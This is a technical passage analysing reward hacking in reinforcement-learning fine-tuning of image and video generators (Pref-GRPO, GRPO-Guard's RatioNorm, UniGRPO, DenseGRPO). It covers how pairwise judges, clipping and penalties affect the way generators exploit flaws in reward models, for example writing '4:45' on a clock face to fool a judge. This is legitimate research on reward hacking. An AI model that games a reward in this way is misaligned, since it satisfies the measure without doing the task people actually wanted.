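The success of the transformed rewards on FLUX is hard to reconcile with the illusory-advantage argument, because outside scores improved under a method that keeps the division and can increase the effect of a tiny gap in reward. Suppose the expected reward is 0.3025, which falls between the second and third scores of the tight group, and $\lambda = 1$. The transformation adds 1 to the upper two scores, and the normalised advantages become about −1, −1, +1 and +1. A gap of 0.001 between the second and third pictures then produces nearly the largest difference in advantage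 within the group. The transformation can have this effect although the original loss still applies alongside the transformed one, but it changes little in a tight group that lies entirely above or below the expected reward.

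## Do pairwise-preference rewards stop it?

Wang and colleagues propose Pref-GRPO as a remedy for the illusory advantage. It keeps the division by the standard deviation but replaces each picture's score with its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins against the other pictures in its group. On FLUX.1-dev it beat all their pointwise rewards, and the printed pictures show neither garish colours nor the dark style. However, most of the measured improvement comes from the model that makes the comparisons. Switching from scores to comparisons adds much less, though it seems to weaken the dark drift.

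### From scores to win rates

One training step works as follows.

1. Generate a group of $G$ pictures for one prompt with the SDE sampler, all from the same starting noise.
2. Give each pair of pictures, with the prompt, to UnifiedReward-Think, a vision-language model that writes out its reasoning and then names the better picture.
3. Compute the win rate of each picture,

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}(x_i \succ x_j),$$

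where $x_i \succ x_j$ means that the judge preferred picture $i$ to picture $j$.

4. Normalise the win rates within the group as if they were ordinary rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{w_i - \text{mean}(w_1,\dots,w_G)}{\text{std}(w_1,\dots,w_G)} .$$

5. Update the model with the usual clipped objective.

A group of eight images forms 28 pairs, and each image appears in seven of them. An image that wins five of those seven comparisons has a win rate of 0.71.

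Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with pairwise-preference rewards on 64 H20 GPUs, using the same 5,000 prompts, groups of eight and 25 denoising steps as their pointwise baselines. They expect win rates to spread out between 0 and 1 instead of clustering, and rankings to stay the same when scores fluctuate slightly. They also expect this approach to help because people find it easier to compare two similar pictures than to grade each one.

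### Results on FLUX.1-dev

The strongest of the pointwise baselines was the run on UnifiedReward.

| Measure | Base model | UnifiedReward | Pref-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniGenBench, overall | 61.30 | 63.62 | 69.46 |
| UniGenBench, text | 32.18 | 34.44 | 47.13 |
| UniGenBench, logical reasoning | 30.91 | 32.05 | 44.09 |
| UniGenBench, several concepts combined | 47.04 | 52.32 | 62.43 |
| UniGenBench, grammar | 60.96 | 62.43 | 63.27 |
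| GenEval | 62.92 | 67.28 | 70.53 |
| T2I-CompBench | 48.17 | 50.20 | 51.85 |
| UnifiedReward score | 3.04 | 3.14 | 3.26 |
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.88 | 23.02 |
| ImageReward | 1.27 | 1.38 | 1.44 |
| Aesthetic | 6.13 | 6.31 | 6.52 |

Pref-GRPO scores best on every line. Its biggest gains are in lettering and in prompts that involve cause or contrast. The grammar score, which covers skills such as pronouns and negation, hardly changes.

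The lead over the UnifiedReward run is 5.8 points on UniGenBench, but only 3.3 on GenEval and 1.7 on T2I-CompBench. One possible reason is that the same pipeline generated the UniGenBench prompts and the training prompts. This can't explain the whole lead, because the baselines trained on the same prompts, but a judge that can check detailed requirements benefits more from prompts that contain many of them. The rise in the UnifiedReward score is also weak evidence, since UnifiedReward and the judge belong to the same model family. The PickScore lead of 0.14 corresponds to a predicted preference of only about 53 to 47.

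These numbers can't show that hacking has stopped, because they all rose in the UnifiedReward run too, even as the images turned dark. The evidence that Pref-GRPO's gains are sound is visual. In the examples Wang and colleagues print, its images keep the ordinary look of FLUX.1-dev, and they report no drift over prolonged training. They don't report a blind comparison by human judges or a measure of diversity across seeds.

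### Is it the ranking or the judge?

Pref-GRPO ranks pictures instead of scoring them, and it also uses a different reward model. Wang and colleagues separated the effects of these two changes with a control run that kept the old reward model, UnifiedReward. They scored each picture with it, compared the scores pair by pair, and trained on the resulting win rates.

| Measure | UnifiedReward scores | Win rates from those scores | Pref-GRPO | Gain from ranking | Gain from new judge |
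|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniGenBench | 63.62 | 64.32 | 69.46 | 0.70 | 5.14 |
| GenEval | 67.28 | 68.13 | 70.53 | 0.85 | 2.40 |
| UnifiedReward score | 3.14 | 3.20 | 3.26 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| PickScore | 22.88 | 22.91 | 23.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| ImageReward | 1.38 | 1.39 | 1.44 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Aesthetic | 6.31 | 6.35 | 6.52 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Ranking accounts for about an eighth of the UniGenBench gain over the UnifiedReward run, and the new judge accounts for the rest. Ranking's share, 0.70, is not far above the benchmark's noise.

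Even so, Wang and colleagues call the relative objective "the key stabilizing factor", because the images drift toward darkness much less when training uses win rates from the same reward model. The ranking therefore seems to reduce the drift in style, while the judge seems to improve fidelity to the prompt. Benchmark scores support the effect on fidelity, but the evidence for the effect on style is one pair of runs and a figure, with no measurement of brightness.

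One line of the table does support the ranking. The control run ended with a higher UnifiedReward score than the run that maximised that score directly. Its score should have been lower if win rates reduced the drift only by making training less effective. A dark finish was evidently not needed to score well, at least if the two models come from comparable stages of training, which the paper doesn't specify.

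Two further runs would have made the case much stronger. One would train on win rates computed from HPSv2 scores, which would be the hardest test of the ranking because HPSv2 produced the most abrupt collapse. The other would use UnifiedReward-Think to score each picture separately and train with ordinary GRPO, to test whether the judge needs to compare pictures at all. The existing runs can't separate the effect of seeing both pictures side by side from the effects of written reasoning and any other differences between the two reward models.

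The new judge, UnifiedReward-Think, agrees with people more often than UnifiedReward. In a follow-up paper, *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested both models on two sets of human choices between images. UnifiedReward-Think matched the human choice in 72.3% of cases on one set, compared with 71.5% for UnifiedReward, and in 66.0% on the other, compared with 60.0%. These gains in accuracy are modest for such a large difference in training results.

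### What the division does to a win rate

Because Pref-GRPO still divides by the standard deviation, it's worth working out what the division does now.

If the judge's verdicts form a consistent order from worst to best, the win rates in a group are always $0, \tfrac{1}{G-1}, \tfrac{2}{G-1}, \dots, 1$. Their mean is one half, and their standard deviation depends only on the size of the group:

$$\sigma_w = \sqrt{\frac{G+1}{12\,(G-1)}} .$$

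For eight pictures this is 0.33, far wider than the spread of raw HPSv2 scores. Wang and colleagues count the wider spread as a benefit in itself. But a wider spread before the division doesn't make the advantages any smaller or more trustworthy afterwards. The two groups of four pictures from the earlier example, one with scores between 0.301 and 0.306 and the other with scores between 0.20 and 0.45, show this:

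| Advantages, the same in both groups | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scores | −1.07 | −0.53 | 0 | +1.60 |
| From win rates | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |

The tight group still pushes the model exactly as hard as the wide one. The amplification is even stronger between the tight group's second and third pictures. They are only 0.001 apart, but the gap between their advantages grows from 0.53 to 0.89.

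What ranking does change is the distribution of advantages inside the group. The largest advantage a picture can get from a consistent ranking is

$$A_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{3\,(G-1)}{G+1}},$$

or 1.53 in a group of eight, compared with 2.65 for scores. Suppose one picture happens on a flaw in the reward model and scores far above seven others that score alike. Under ordinary GRPO, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and dominates the group. Under ranking, it gets 1.53, however extreme its score. This limit on outliers is probably the best explanation for the weaker dark drift in the control run, though nobody has tested it separately. It slows the spread of an exploit that is still rare, and does less once most pictures in the group share it.

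However, ranking discards real margins as well as false ones. For example, if a prompt asks for a sign with a particular word and only one of eight pictures spells it correctly, a legibility reward of 1 for that picture and 0 for the others gives advantages of 2.65 and −0.38. With a judge that always picks a winner, the correct picture gets only 1.53, and the other seven are spread between −1.53 and +1.09 according to minor differences, so training strongly reinforces the best of the misspelt signs.

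The batch-wide denominator that Lee and colleagues found in Flow-GRPO's code makes almost no difference to win rates, because every comparison has one winner. The average win rate is therefore one half in every group, and with consistent verdicts the spread is also the same. With scores, the batch-wide denominator gives very little influence to tight groups, meaning those whose scores are close together. If Wang and colleagues' baselines used this version, switching to win rates gave tight groups more influence, and the drift still weakened, although their explanation implies that these groups should have less. If the baselines used the group-wide version, the influence of tight groups stayed the same. In either case, Pref-GRPO did not work by shrinking the updates from nearly equal pictures.

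A pairwise judge could in principle shrink the advantages when it has no real basis for choosing. Its verdicts should then be close to random, and random verdicts produce win rates that bunch together. If eight pictures were judged by coin toss, their win rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.33 for a consistent order. The narrower spread is a usable sign that the judge is unsure, but dividing by the group's own standard deviation removes the difference.

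Because the mean win rate is one half throughout training, it can't show whether the model is improving, and it can't diverge from a gold score in the way that usually reveals hacking. Developers have to monitor something else, such as the CLIP score, which Wang, Zang and colleagues plot during their pairwise runs.

### Random errors and consistent ones

To find out how much the method depends on a reliable judge, Wang and colleagues flipped each verdict with a probability of 10% during training. The model got slightly worse. UniGenBench fell from 69.46 to 67.92, GenEval from 70.53 to 70.12, T2I-CompBench from 51.85 to 51.03 and PickScore from 23.02 to 22.90. All four are still above the scores of the UnifiedReward run, although the lead in PickScore is only 0.02. (In the paper's table for this test, the row for HPSv2 with CLIP repeats the scores of HPSv2 alone. The noisy version of Pref-GRPO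 also beats that run's correct scores from the main results.)

A mild loss is what the arithmetic predicts. If each verdict flips with probability $p$, the expected win rate $w'$ of a picture satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[w'_i] - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2p)\left(w_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If each verdict is flipped with probability $p=0.1$, the differences between the pictures' expected win rates shrink by a fifth, but the order of the pictures stays the same. In a group of eight pictures whose original verdicts are consistent, the noisy win rates still have a correlation of about 0.92 with the clean ones.

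At least one known source of error could realistically flip 10% of verdicts. Vision-language judges sometimes change their verdict when the two candidates swap places. Han, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AesRM* for the two AesRM judges, which they trained to compare the aesthetics of videos, and for UniRM, a general reward model. On pairs labelled by experts, swapping the order changed 16% and 21% of the AesRM judges' verdicts and 30% of UniRM's. On a public benchmark of user preferences, it changed 10% to 11% of verdicts for all three. When a verdict depends on the order and the order is random, the verdict is wrong half the time, so instability of 10% to 30% acts like flipping 5% to 15% of verdicts.

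Pref-GRPO is probably exposed to such errors. The paper defines win rates over ordered pairs, which would mean judging each pair in both orders, but its count of 112 requests for four groups of eight matches one judgement per pair. The errors should do little harm beyond adding noise, because a picture's place in the group is unrelated to its content. Han and colleagues, using another training method, judge each pair in both orders and average the two results, which doubles the number of judgements.

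Random flips don't test for systematic bias, which is more dangerous. Suppose eight pictures are equally good and differ only in brightness, and the judge picks the darker one 60% of the time. On average, the darkest picture then wins 60% of its comparisons and the lightest wins 40%. Unlike random flips, this bias favors darker pictures at every step. If the judge always picks the darker picture, the win rates rank the pictures exactly from darkest to lightest, and the group's entire update goes toward making pictures darker. As with scores, the strength of the bias makes no difference. Wang and colleagues argue that ranking makes training less sensitive to bias, but this is true only for biases too small to change the order of the pictures.

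*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes the kind of bias that would survive a switch to pairwise preferences. Its learned reward model favoured pictures with people in them, so the generator sometimes added human figures that weren't in the prompt. The generator also moved towards an anime style whenever the prompt didn't specify a realistic one. Early in training the reward and the held-out PickScore rose together, but later PickScore stalled or declined. This was an ordinary scoring model, not a pairwise judge, but if it reliably gives the picture with the extra person a higher score, that picture would also win a pairwise comparison.

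Vision-language judges can be fooled by content as well as style. *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025) used one as a reward to search for better pictures during generation, without training the generator. The prompt asked for an analogue clock showing exactly 4:45, and the judge was asked whether the clock showed that time. The search found a picture with "4:45" written on the clock face, and the judge gave it a high reward. More explicit questions helped, and splitting the question into several simpler ones worked better still. This judge answered yes or no about single pictures, but one that compares pictures could make the same mistake. If the hands were wrong on both clocks, it could prefer the one with "4:45" written on it.

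### Adding a second reward, and the cost

Wang and colleagues also trained with Pref-GRPO and a CLIP score together, and saw no obvious hacking. UniGenBench rose from 69.46 to 70.02 and GenEval from 70.53 to 71.26. All four quality scores fell slightly, including PickScore, from 23.02 to 22.86, and Aesthetic, from 6.52 to 6.44. They conclude that the pairwise reward limits hacking of an added score. But adding HPSv2 to Pref-GRPO would have been a harder test, because CLIP was not the reward that ruined the pictures.

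Comparing every pair takes $G(G-1)/2$ judgements per group, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the group size. Wang and colleagues timed the reward computation with four H800 GPUs for training and four more for the reward model.

| Group size | Scores: requests per step | Scores: time | Pairs: requests per step | Pairs: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 3 s | 112 | 7 s |
| 12 | – | – | 264 | 14 s |
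| 16 | 64 | 5 s | 480 | 22 s |

At a group size of 16, computing the pairwise reward takes 4.4 times as long as computing the scores (the paper gives 3.1 times, which doesn't match its timings). It needs 7.5 times as many requests, but the server handles many of them in parallel. The difference in total time per training step is much smaller, because generating the images takes most of that time. Wang, Zang and colleagues measured 109 seconds per step on FLUX.1-dev with UnifiedReward and 124 seconds with UnifiedReward-Think. For a small team, needing extra GPUs to serve the judge may matter more than the added time.

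### Criteria that change with the prompt

The follow-up by Wang, Zang and colleagues keeps the win rates but changes the judge again. Six of its seven authors also worked on Pref-GRPO, so it is not an independent replication. The new judge, UnifiedReward-Flex, adapts its criteria to the prompt. It always compares two pictures on prompt match, visual quality and aesthetics, but the detailed criteria under each heading vary. It can also add headings, such as narrative and interaction for a prompt about a child healing a wounded mythical beast.

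Each comparison produces a winner under each of the three fixed headings and an overall winner. Training combines two advantages,

$$A_i = \alpha A_i^{\text{dim}} + (1-\alpha)\,A_i^{\text{overall}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.7,$$

where $A^{\text{dim}}$ comes from the average of the three separate win rates and $A^{\text{overall}}$ from the overall win rate. This restores some of the information that a single ranking discards. A glossy picture that always wins on aesthetics and always loses on fidelity no longer counts as simply better or worse than its rivals.

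FLUX.1-dev was trained with groups of nine images, 15 denoising steps and no KL penalty. The UniGenBench scores below come from a different automatic grader than the earlier ones, so only the differences within the table are meaningful.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 59.39 | 62.18 | 48.57 | 22.70 |
| HPSv2 | 57.77 | 58.43 | 44.84 | 23.12 |
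| HPSv3 | 57.98 | 61.14 | 46.46 | 23.26 |
| PickScore | 58.63 | 58.76 | 45.92 | 23.78 |
| UnifiedReward | 60.87 | 66.25 | 49.13 | 23.31 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 68.89 | 68.20 | 50.10 | 23.38 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | 73.95 | 69.62 | 51.37 | 23.42 |

Training with any of the three pointwise preference models raises PickScore and lowers scores on all three tests of prompt fidelity, which is the usual pattern of reward hacking. Neither pairwise judge produces this pattern, and a KL penalty can't be the reason because these runs had none. The original Pref-GRPO results don't settle whether a penalty prevented hacking, because the paper doesn't state how strong its penalty was.

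The gains are again much larger on UniGenBench than elsewhere. Compared with UnifiedReward, UnifiedReward-Think adds 8.0 points there, 2.0 on GenEval and 1.0 on T2I-CompBench. UnifiedReward-Flex adds another 5.1 points on UniGenBench but only 1.4 and 1.3 on the other two. Familiar prompts may explain part of this, because the training prompts come from UniGenBench++. The model used to score the results may also contribute. It is a 32-billion-parameter version of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, and UnifiedReward-Flex is built on a Qwen3-VL version of UnifiedReward-Think. If the reward model and the scoring model make some of the same mistakes, training would reward those mistakes and the benchmark would then give them high scores. Gemini, which scored the original Pref-GRPO results, was a safer choice in this respect.

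Varying $\alpha$ gives some idea of where the gain comes from. With $\alpha = 0$, which leaves only the overall win rate, UnifiedReward-Flex scored 71.13 on UniGenBench, so the separate headings contribute up to 2.8 points. The remaining 2.2 points of its lead over UnifiedReward-Think would come from a better judge, if the UnifiedReward-Think run also used a single overall win rate, as Pref-GRPO does.

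Wang, Zang and colleagues repeated the training on FLUX.2-klein-base-9B, a stronger base model. The UniGenBench score rose from 78.93 to 81.54, GenEval from 78.99 to 81.22 and T2I-CompBench from 53.72 to 58.62. The T2I-CompBench gain was bigger than on FLUX.1-dev, so there is no sign here that a preference reward helps a weak model but harms a strong one. Training steps on FLUX.1-dev took 143 seconds with UnifiedReward-Flex, about a third longer than with UnifiedReward's scores.

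### Pairwise rewards for video

The same team trained the video model Wan2.1-T2V-14B with groups of six clips and a small KL penalty of 0.004. Dynamic Degree, one of the automatic video measures in VBench, estimates how much movement the clips contain. The base model scored 58.6. Training on VideoAlign, a pointwise reward, lowered the score to 41.6, so the clips became more static. UnifiedReward-Think left it almost unchanged at 58.3, and UnifiedReward-Flex raised it to 70.8.

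The pairwise judges seem to have avoided this failure, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking because each run also used a different reward model. UnifiedReward-Flex can add a heading for action and physics when a prompt calls for movement, which may explain its result better than the use of win rates. More movement is also not always an improvement, and a judge that consistently favored busy clips would raise Dynamic Degree too. On the newer Wan2.2-T2V-A14B, where the base model already scored 80.0, training raised Dynamic Degree only to 80.5.

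Han and colleagues, a different group, tested Pref-GRPO on Wan2.2-TI2V-5B with four rewards: their two AesRM judges and two scoring models, Aesthetic and the visual-quality part of VideoAlign. The first three columns below are average scores. The last is the percentage of clips that AesRM-Base judged better than the base model's, minus the percentage it judged worse.

| Reward used in Pref-GRPO | Aesthetic | VideoAlign, visual quality | UniRM | AesRM-Base, wins minus losses |
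|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.505 | −0.592 | 2.817 | – |
| Aesthetic | 5.523 | −0.535 | 2.845 | 16.1 |
| VideoAlign, visual quality | 5.529 | −0.534 | 2.855 | 11.1 |
| AesRM-Base | 5.531 | −0.507 | 2.864 | 14.8 |
| AesRM-CoT | 5.536 | −0.505 | 2.849 | 16.4 |

All scores improve a little with each of the four rewards, and the results are similar. The model trained on the simple Aesthetic scorer scores slightly higher on AesRM-Base than the model trained on AesRM-Base itself. These results are quite different from those for FLUX.1-dev, where the new judge accounted for most of the improvement. Judges of general aesthetics may help less than judges that check whether a picture contains what the prompt asked for.

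The table can't show whether ranking prevented hacking, because it has no run with ordinary GRPO on the same rewards. The changes are also so small that training may have stopped well before hacking would have begun. Han and colleagues asked experts to compare videos from before and after training, but only for a model trained with a different method, a form of supervised fine-tuning that weights each example by its reward.

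Han and colleagues also ran into reward hacking earlier, while training AesRM-CoT with GRPO. In 78% of the training pairs, experts had found no difference in camera work and composition. The judge learned to report a tie on this dimension almost regardless of the videos, even when its written reasoning described a difference. They reduced the problem by giving the judge partial credit for picking a winner when the reference answer had one, even if it picked the wrong one. Without this fix, the constant ties would have given video training almost no signal about composition.

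## Why does clipping fail to restrain the update, and do faster variants hack sooner?

Clipping is meant to limit how far a single batch can move the model, whatever the reward. According to *GRPO-Guard* (October 2025, later published at CVPR 2026), it does this badly in flow models. The upper bound of $1+\varepsilon$ on the probability ratio should stop the model from making high-scoring pictures ever more probable, but in the paper's logs of Flow-GRPO training, no ratio ever exceeds that bound.

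### Why the ratio sits below 1

An update moves the predicted mean of a denoising step from $\mu_{\text{old}}$ to $\mu_\theta$. Measured in units of the noise that the sampler adds at that step, the shift is

$$\delta = \frac{\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{old}}}{\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}} .$$

The stored latent is $\mu_{\text{old}} + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\epsilon$. Inserting it into the log-probability under each model and subtracting gives

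$$\log r = \delta\cdot\epsilon - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta\|^2 .$$

The first term averages to zero because $\epsilon$ is zero-mean noise, so the mean log-ratio equals the second term, $-\tfrac12\|\delta\|^2$, which is never positive. In terms of the unscaled shift $\Delta\mu$, this is $-\|\Delta\mu\|^2/(2\sigma_t^2\Delta t)$. The typical ratio therefore falls as the model moves further, whether the picture is good or bad.

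Clipping's lower bound applies only to low-scoring pictures and its upper bound only to high-scoring ones. If all the ratios skew low, clipping therefore mainly limits the push away from low-scoring pictures. Training still pulls the model towards high-scoring ones, including those that score well because of a flaw in the reward.

### A ratio that ought to average 1

*GRPO-Guard* also reports that the mean of the ratio itself falls below 1. For a true importance ratio this is impossible, because under the old model

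$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \int \pi_{\text{old}}(x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(x)}\,dx = \int \pi_\theta(x)\,dx = 1 .$$

The mean ratio can be 1 even when the mean logarithm is negative, since a few very large ratios can balance many small ones. But the ratios in these runs are never large. The paper gives their typical range as 0.999 to 1.001, and the negative term is negligible for a true ratio that close to 1. If the log-ratio had a standard deviation of 0.0003, for example, its mean would be only −0.00000005. More than a third of the ratios would then exceed the upper clipping bound of 1.0001, but the training logs show none above it.

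The paper's reported ratios make sense if the training code averages the log-probability over the latent's coordinates instead of summing it. This is an inference from those ratios, since the paper's formulas contain no such average. A 512-by-512 image in SD3.5-M has a latent of 65,536 coordinates. Suppose an update shifts each coordinate by 0.02 noise standard deviations.

| | Log-probabilities added up | Log-probabilities averaged |
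|---|---|---|
| Mean log-ratio | −13.1 | −0.0002 |
| Spread of the log-ratio | 5.1 | 0.00008 |
| Mean ratio | 1 | 0.9998 |

When the log-probabilities are summed, the typical ratio is about two millionths, and extremely rare, enormous values bring the mean up to 1. Averaging them instead is equivalent to taking the 65,536th root of the ratio. This brings all the values close to 1, so the enormous ones no longer offset the rest and the mean drops below 1.

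With the clip range of 0.0001 used in these Flow-GRPO runs, about 90% of the averaged ratios in the example are below the lower bound, and only about one in 16,000 is above the upper bound. Changing the size of the shift wouldn't raise that fraction much, because a smaller shift keeps the ratio close to 1 and a larger one lowers it further. With $D$ coordinates, the upper bound is at least $\sqrt{2\varepsilon D}$ standard deviations above the mean, whatever the size of the shift. That is 3.6 here, so at most about one ratio in 7,000 exceeds the bound.

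This calculation assumes that the shift is unrelated to the noise in the stored latent. But training moves the mean towards the noise that led to a good picture, which raises the ratios of good pictures somewhat. Judging by the logs, this effect seems too small to matter, perhaps because one set of weights has to work for many pictures at once.

The log-ratio is biased downward for any two distributions that differ, including distributions over tokens, because its mean is minus the KL divergence from the old step to the new one. The paper instead attributes the bias to the Gaussian form of the steps, which it contrasts with the discrete tokens of language models. The bias is larger in denoising because each step sets tens of thousands of numbers at once, and tiny shifts in each of them add up.

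### One clip range for unequal steps

At most denoising steps, Flow-GRPO's clipping has no effect in either direction. In its logs, ratios fall below the lower bound, $1-\varepsilon$, in large numbers only at the last step. The same change in velocity moves both the mean log-ratio and the KL penalty 81 times as far at $t=0.1$ as at $t=0.9$, so no single clip range suits both ends of the path.

*GRPO-Guard* compares the finished images that a hacked model and the base model predict at different denoising steps. At the noisy steps, the hacked model predicts little more than the main subjects, such as a dog and a table, and the layout settles too early. At the final steps, it no longer refines detail and leaves noise and artefacts behind. The paper links this damage to the missing clipping, but a long run on a flawed reward could damage every stage even if clipping worked.

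### Repairing the ratio

One could give each step its own clip range, but that would mean tuning many numbers for every model and task. *GRPO-Guard* instead corrects the ratio with a procedure it calls RatioNorm:

$$\log \hat r = \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\Big(\log r + \tfrac12\|\delta\|^2\Big) = (\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{old}})\cdot\epsilon .$$

Adding $\tfrac12\|\delta\|^2$ moves the mean log-ratio back to zero. In the example, this alone would put about 10% of the ratios beyond each bound. Multiplying by the noise scale then makes the spread depend on how far the step's mean moved, not on the step's noise level. The result is no longer a ratio of two probabilities, but this matters little because ratios within a thousandth of 1 hardly affect the gradient.

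A second correction concerns the size of the gradients. At the first update on a batch, the gradient that reaches the velocity network from one step is proportional to

$$\frac{h_t\sqrt{\Delta t}}{\sigma_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad h_t = 1 + \frac{\sigma_t^2(1-t)}{2t},$$

where $h_t$ is a constant of about 1.25 under Flow-GRPO's noise schedule. Dividing by a shrinking $\sigma_t$ makes the late steps dominate, and the paper measures a variation of about 20-fold across steps. RatioNorm changes the factor to $h_t\,\Delta t$. This still varies when the sampler's steps differ in length, so the loss for each step also gets a weight of $1/\Delta t$. With both corrections, the measured variation falls to about 2.5-fold.

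(For DanceGRPO, where $h_t$ changes over time, the paper gives the weight as $h_t/\Delta t$. The algebra calls for $1/(h_t\,\Delta t)$, though the difference is small except near the end of the path.)

### Less damage at the same reward

The main experiments compare plain and repaired training after the same number of steps, without a KL penalty. The gold average is the mean of the HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward scores, each divided by the base model's score, so the base model scores 1.

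| Base model and algorithm | Training reward | Training score, plain | Training score, repaired | Gold average, plain | Gold average, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, Flow-GRPO | GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD3.5-M, Flow-GRPO | Text rendering | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD3.5-M, Flow-GRPO | PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
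| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | Text rendering | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

In every row, the repaired run has a better gold average at nearly the same training score. It also keeps more of the abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Training SD3.5-M on text without the repair lowers its GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.52, while the repaired version ends at 0.65. In the printed pictures, plain DanceGRPO leaves horizontal and vertical stripes on FLUX.1-dev's images. In SD3.5-M's text run without the repair, lettering starts to spread across the picture about midway through training and eventually replaces the scene.

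The repair is much weaker on SD3.5-M with GenEval, where it recovers only about a third of the drop in the average gold score and leaves the model clearly below its starting point. A KL penalty seems to do better there. ImageReward rose from 0.87 to 1.03 in Flow-GRPO's run with the penalty, which reached a GenEval score of 0.95, but fell from 1.06 to 0.87 in the repaired run. The two papers measure ImageReward on different prompts, however.

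The size of the gains also depends on how the gold average is calculated. ImageReward has an arbitrary zero point, so the ratio of two ImageReward scores has no fixed meaning, yet ImageReward alone accounts for about two thirds of the improvement from 0.88 to 0.99 on text. The direction of the gains is more certain, because all three metrics improve in all five comparisons.

A more serious doubt is that the repaired runs use different settings. Their learning rate is 0.0001 on SD3.5-M and 0.0002 on FLUX.1-dev, against 0.0003 for the plain runs, and they clip more tightly. Their clip range of 0.000002 applies to the rescaled ratio. With ten even steps, it corresponds to about 0.000009 on the original scale at $t=0.5$, less than a tenth of the old limit. (For PickScore the paper uses 0.000004, which it calls smaller although it is twice as large.) Some of the benefit may therefore come from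 smaller updates. The PickScore run suggests that this is not the whole explanation, since it reached a higher reward than the plain run in the same 1,020 steps. The paper doesn't report a plain run with the lower learning rate and a tighter clip range, which would help separate the effect of the settings from that of the repair.

The ablation adds the corrections one at a time, in runs that train SD3.5-M on text for 480 steps. Moving the mean back to zero considerably slows the decline of the gold score. Equalising the spread slows it further, but also slightly slows the growth in reward, because more good pictures now reach the upper bound. Adding the gradient weights makes the reward grow moderately faster and the gold score decline even more slowly. The paper presents these results as curves from single runs, so small differences could be chance.

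### Faces, bodies and human judges

In the PickScore runs, the gold average again fails to reflect how different the images look. Plain Flow-GRPO raises it to 1.16, but different seeds produce nearly identical faces, and the bodies have distorted proportions. With the repair, the average rises only to 1.20, although the printed examples show more varied faces and more natural bodies. *GRPO-Guard* doesn't report a diversity score, so these examples are the only evidence that variety improved.

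People also compared 100 pairs of images from plain and repaired models on the GenEval and text tasks, and clearly preferred the repaired models for image quality and overall. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large preference. This supports the claim that the repair reduces damage, but it doesn't show that people prefer the repaired models to the base model, because the comparison only included the hacked baselines.

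### Clipping together with a penalty

The conference supplement to *GRPO-Guard* tests text rendering with and without a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.04$. The penalty slows plain Flow-GRPO substantially. Repaired clipping trains faster, and when combined with the penalty it outperforms Flow-GRPO with the penalty. The two methods therefore complement each other, as one would expect, because clipping limits the update from each batch while the penalty limits how far the model moves over the whole run.

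Clipping responds to the size of a change, regardless of whether the reward was right. The supplement is therefore too generous when it explains the result by saying that repaired clipping detects and cuts off potentially harmful updates while leaving harmless ones alone. The paper's limitations statement is more accurate, because it acknowledges that the method can't remove hacking caused by flaws in the reward model.

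Later work bears this out. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *UniGRPO*, trained a version of Bagel, a model that first writes out its reasoning about a prompt and then generates the picture by flow matching. They adopted RatioNorm for the picture half, but they also kept a penalty for leaving the base model. In place of the usual KL term they used the plain squared difference between velocities,

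$$\|v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\|^2 ,$$

with the same weight at every noise level. Their reason is that the KL term charges very little at noisy steps, which gives training an opening to exploit.

Liu and colleagues tested this choice by training with no penalty, with the KL penalty and with the velocity penalty. With no penalty, the reward on validation prompts rose and then dropped, and the pictures developed unnatural, oversaturated textures. With the KL penalty, grid-like artefacts appeared by step 250, even though the penalty was strong enough to hold back the reward. With the velocity penalty, training was stable and textures were realistic, and the full method raised GenEval from 0.82 to 0.90. The paper's objective includes RatioNorm, but the paper doesn't specify whether it was active in the run without a penalty. If it was, repaired clipping alone didn't prevent hacking on Bagel.

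The adoption is not an independent endorsement, because Jie Liu is an author of *Flow-GRPO*, *GRPO-Guard* and *UniGRPO*.

### Reweighting the steps without repairing the ratio

Many later methods are designed to make the reward rise faster, and several do this by changing the weight of each denoising step. TempFlow-GRPO (2025) multiplies the loss of each step by $\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$, which gives noisy steps more influence. When *GRPO-Guard* tested these weights on text rendering, the reward rose much faster, but the gold score began to collapse much earlier.

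At the first update on a batch, TempFlow-GRPO's weights balance gradients between steps exactly as RatioNorm does, so the main difference between the two is the clipping. The TempFlow-GRPO run, with unrepaired clipping, collapsed early, while the RatioNorm run, with repaired clipping, held up better. This is probably the cleanest evidence that clipping matters, provided that both runs used comparable learning rates and clip ranges. The comparison does not evaluate TempFlow-GRPO as a whole, which also branches trajectories to find out how individual steps affect the reward.

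### A separate reward for every step

Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DenseGRPO*, replace the single reward for the finished picture with a reward for each step. From every intermediate latent $x_t$ they run the ODE sampler to the end and score the resulting picture, which gives a reward $R_t$. The step from $x_t$ to the next latent then earns

$$\Delta R_t = R_{t-\Delta t} - R_t ,$$

and the advantage compares this gain with the gains of the group's other pictures at the same step. Suppose the preview scores 0.26 before a step and 0.29 after it. The step earns 0.03 even if later steps spoil the picture.

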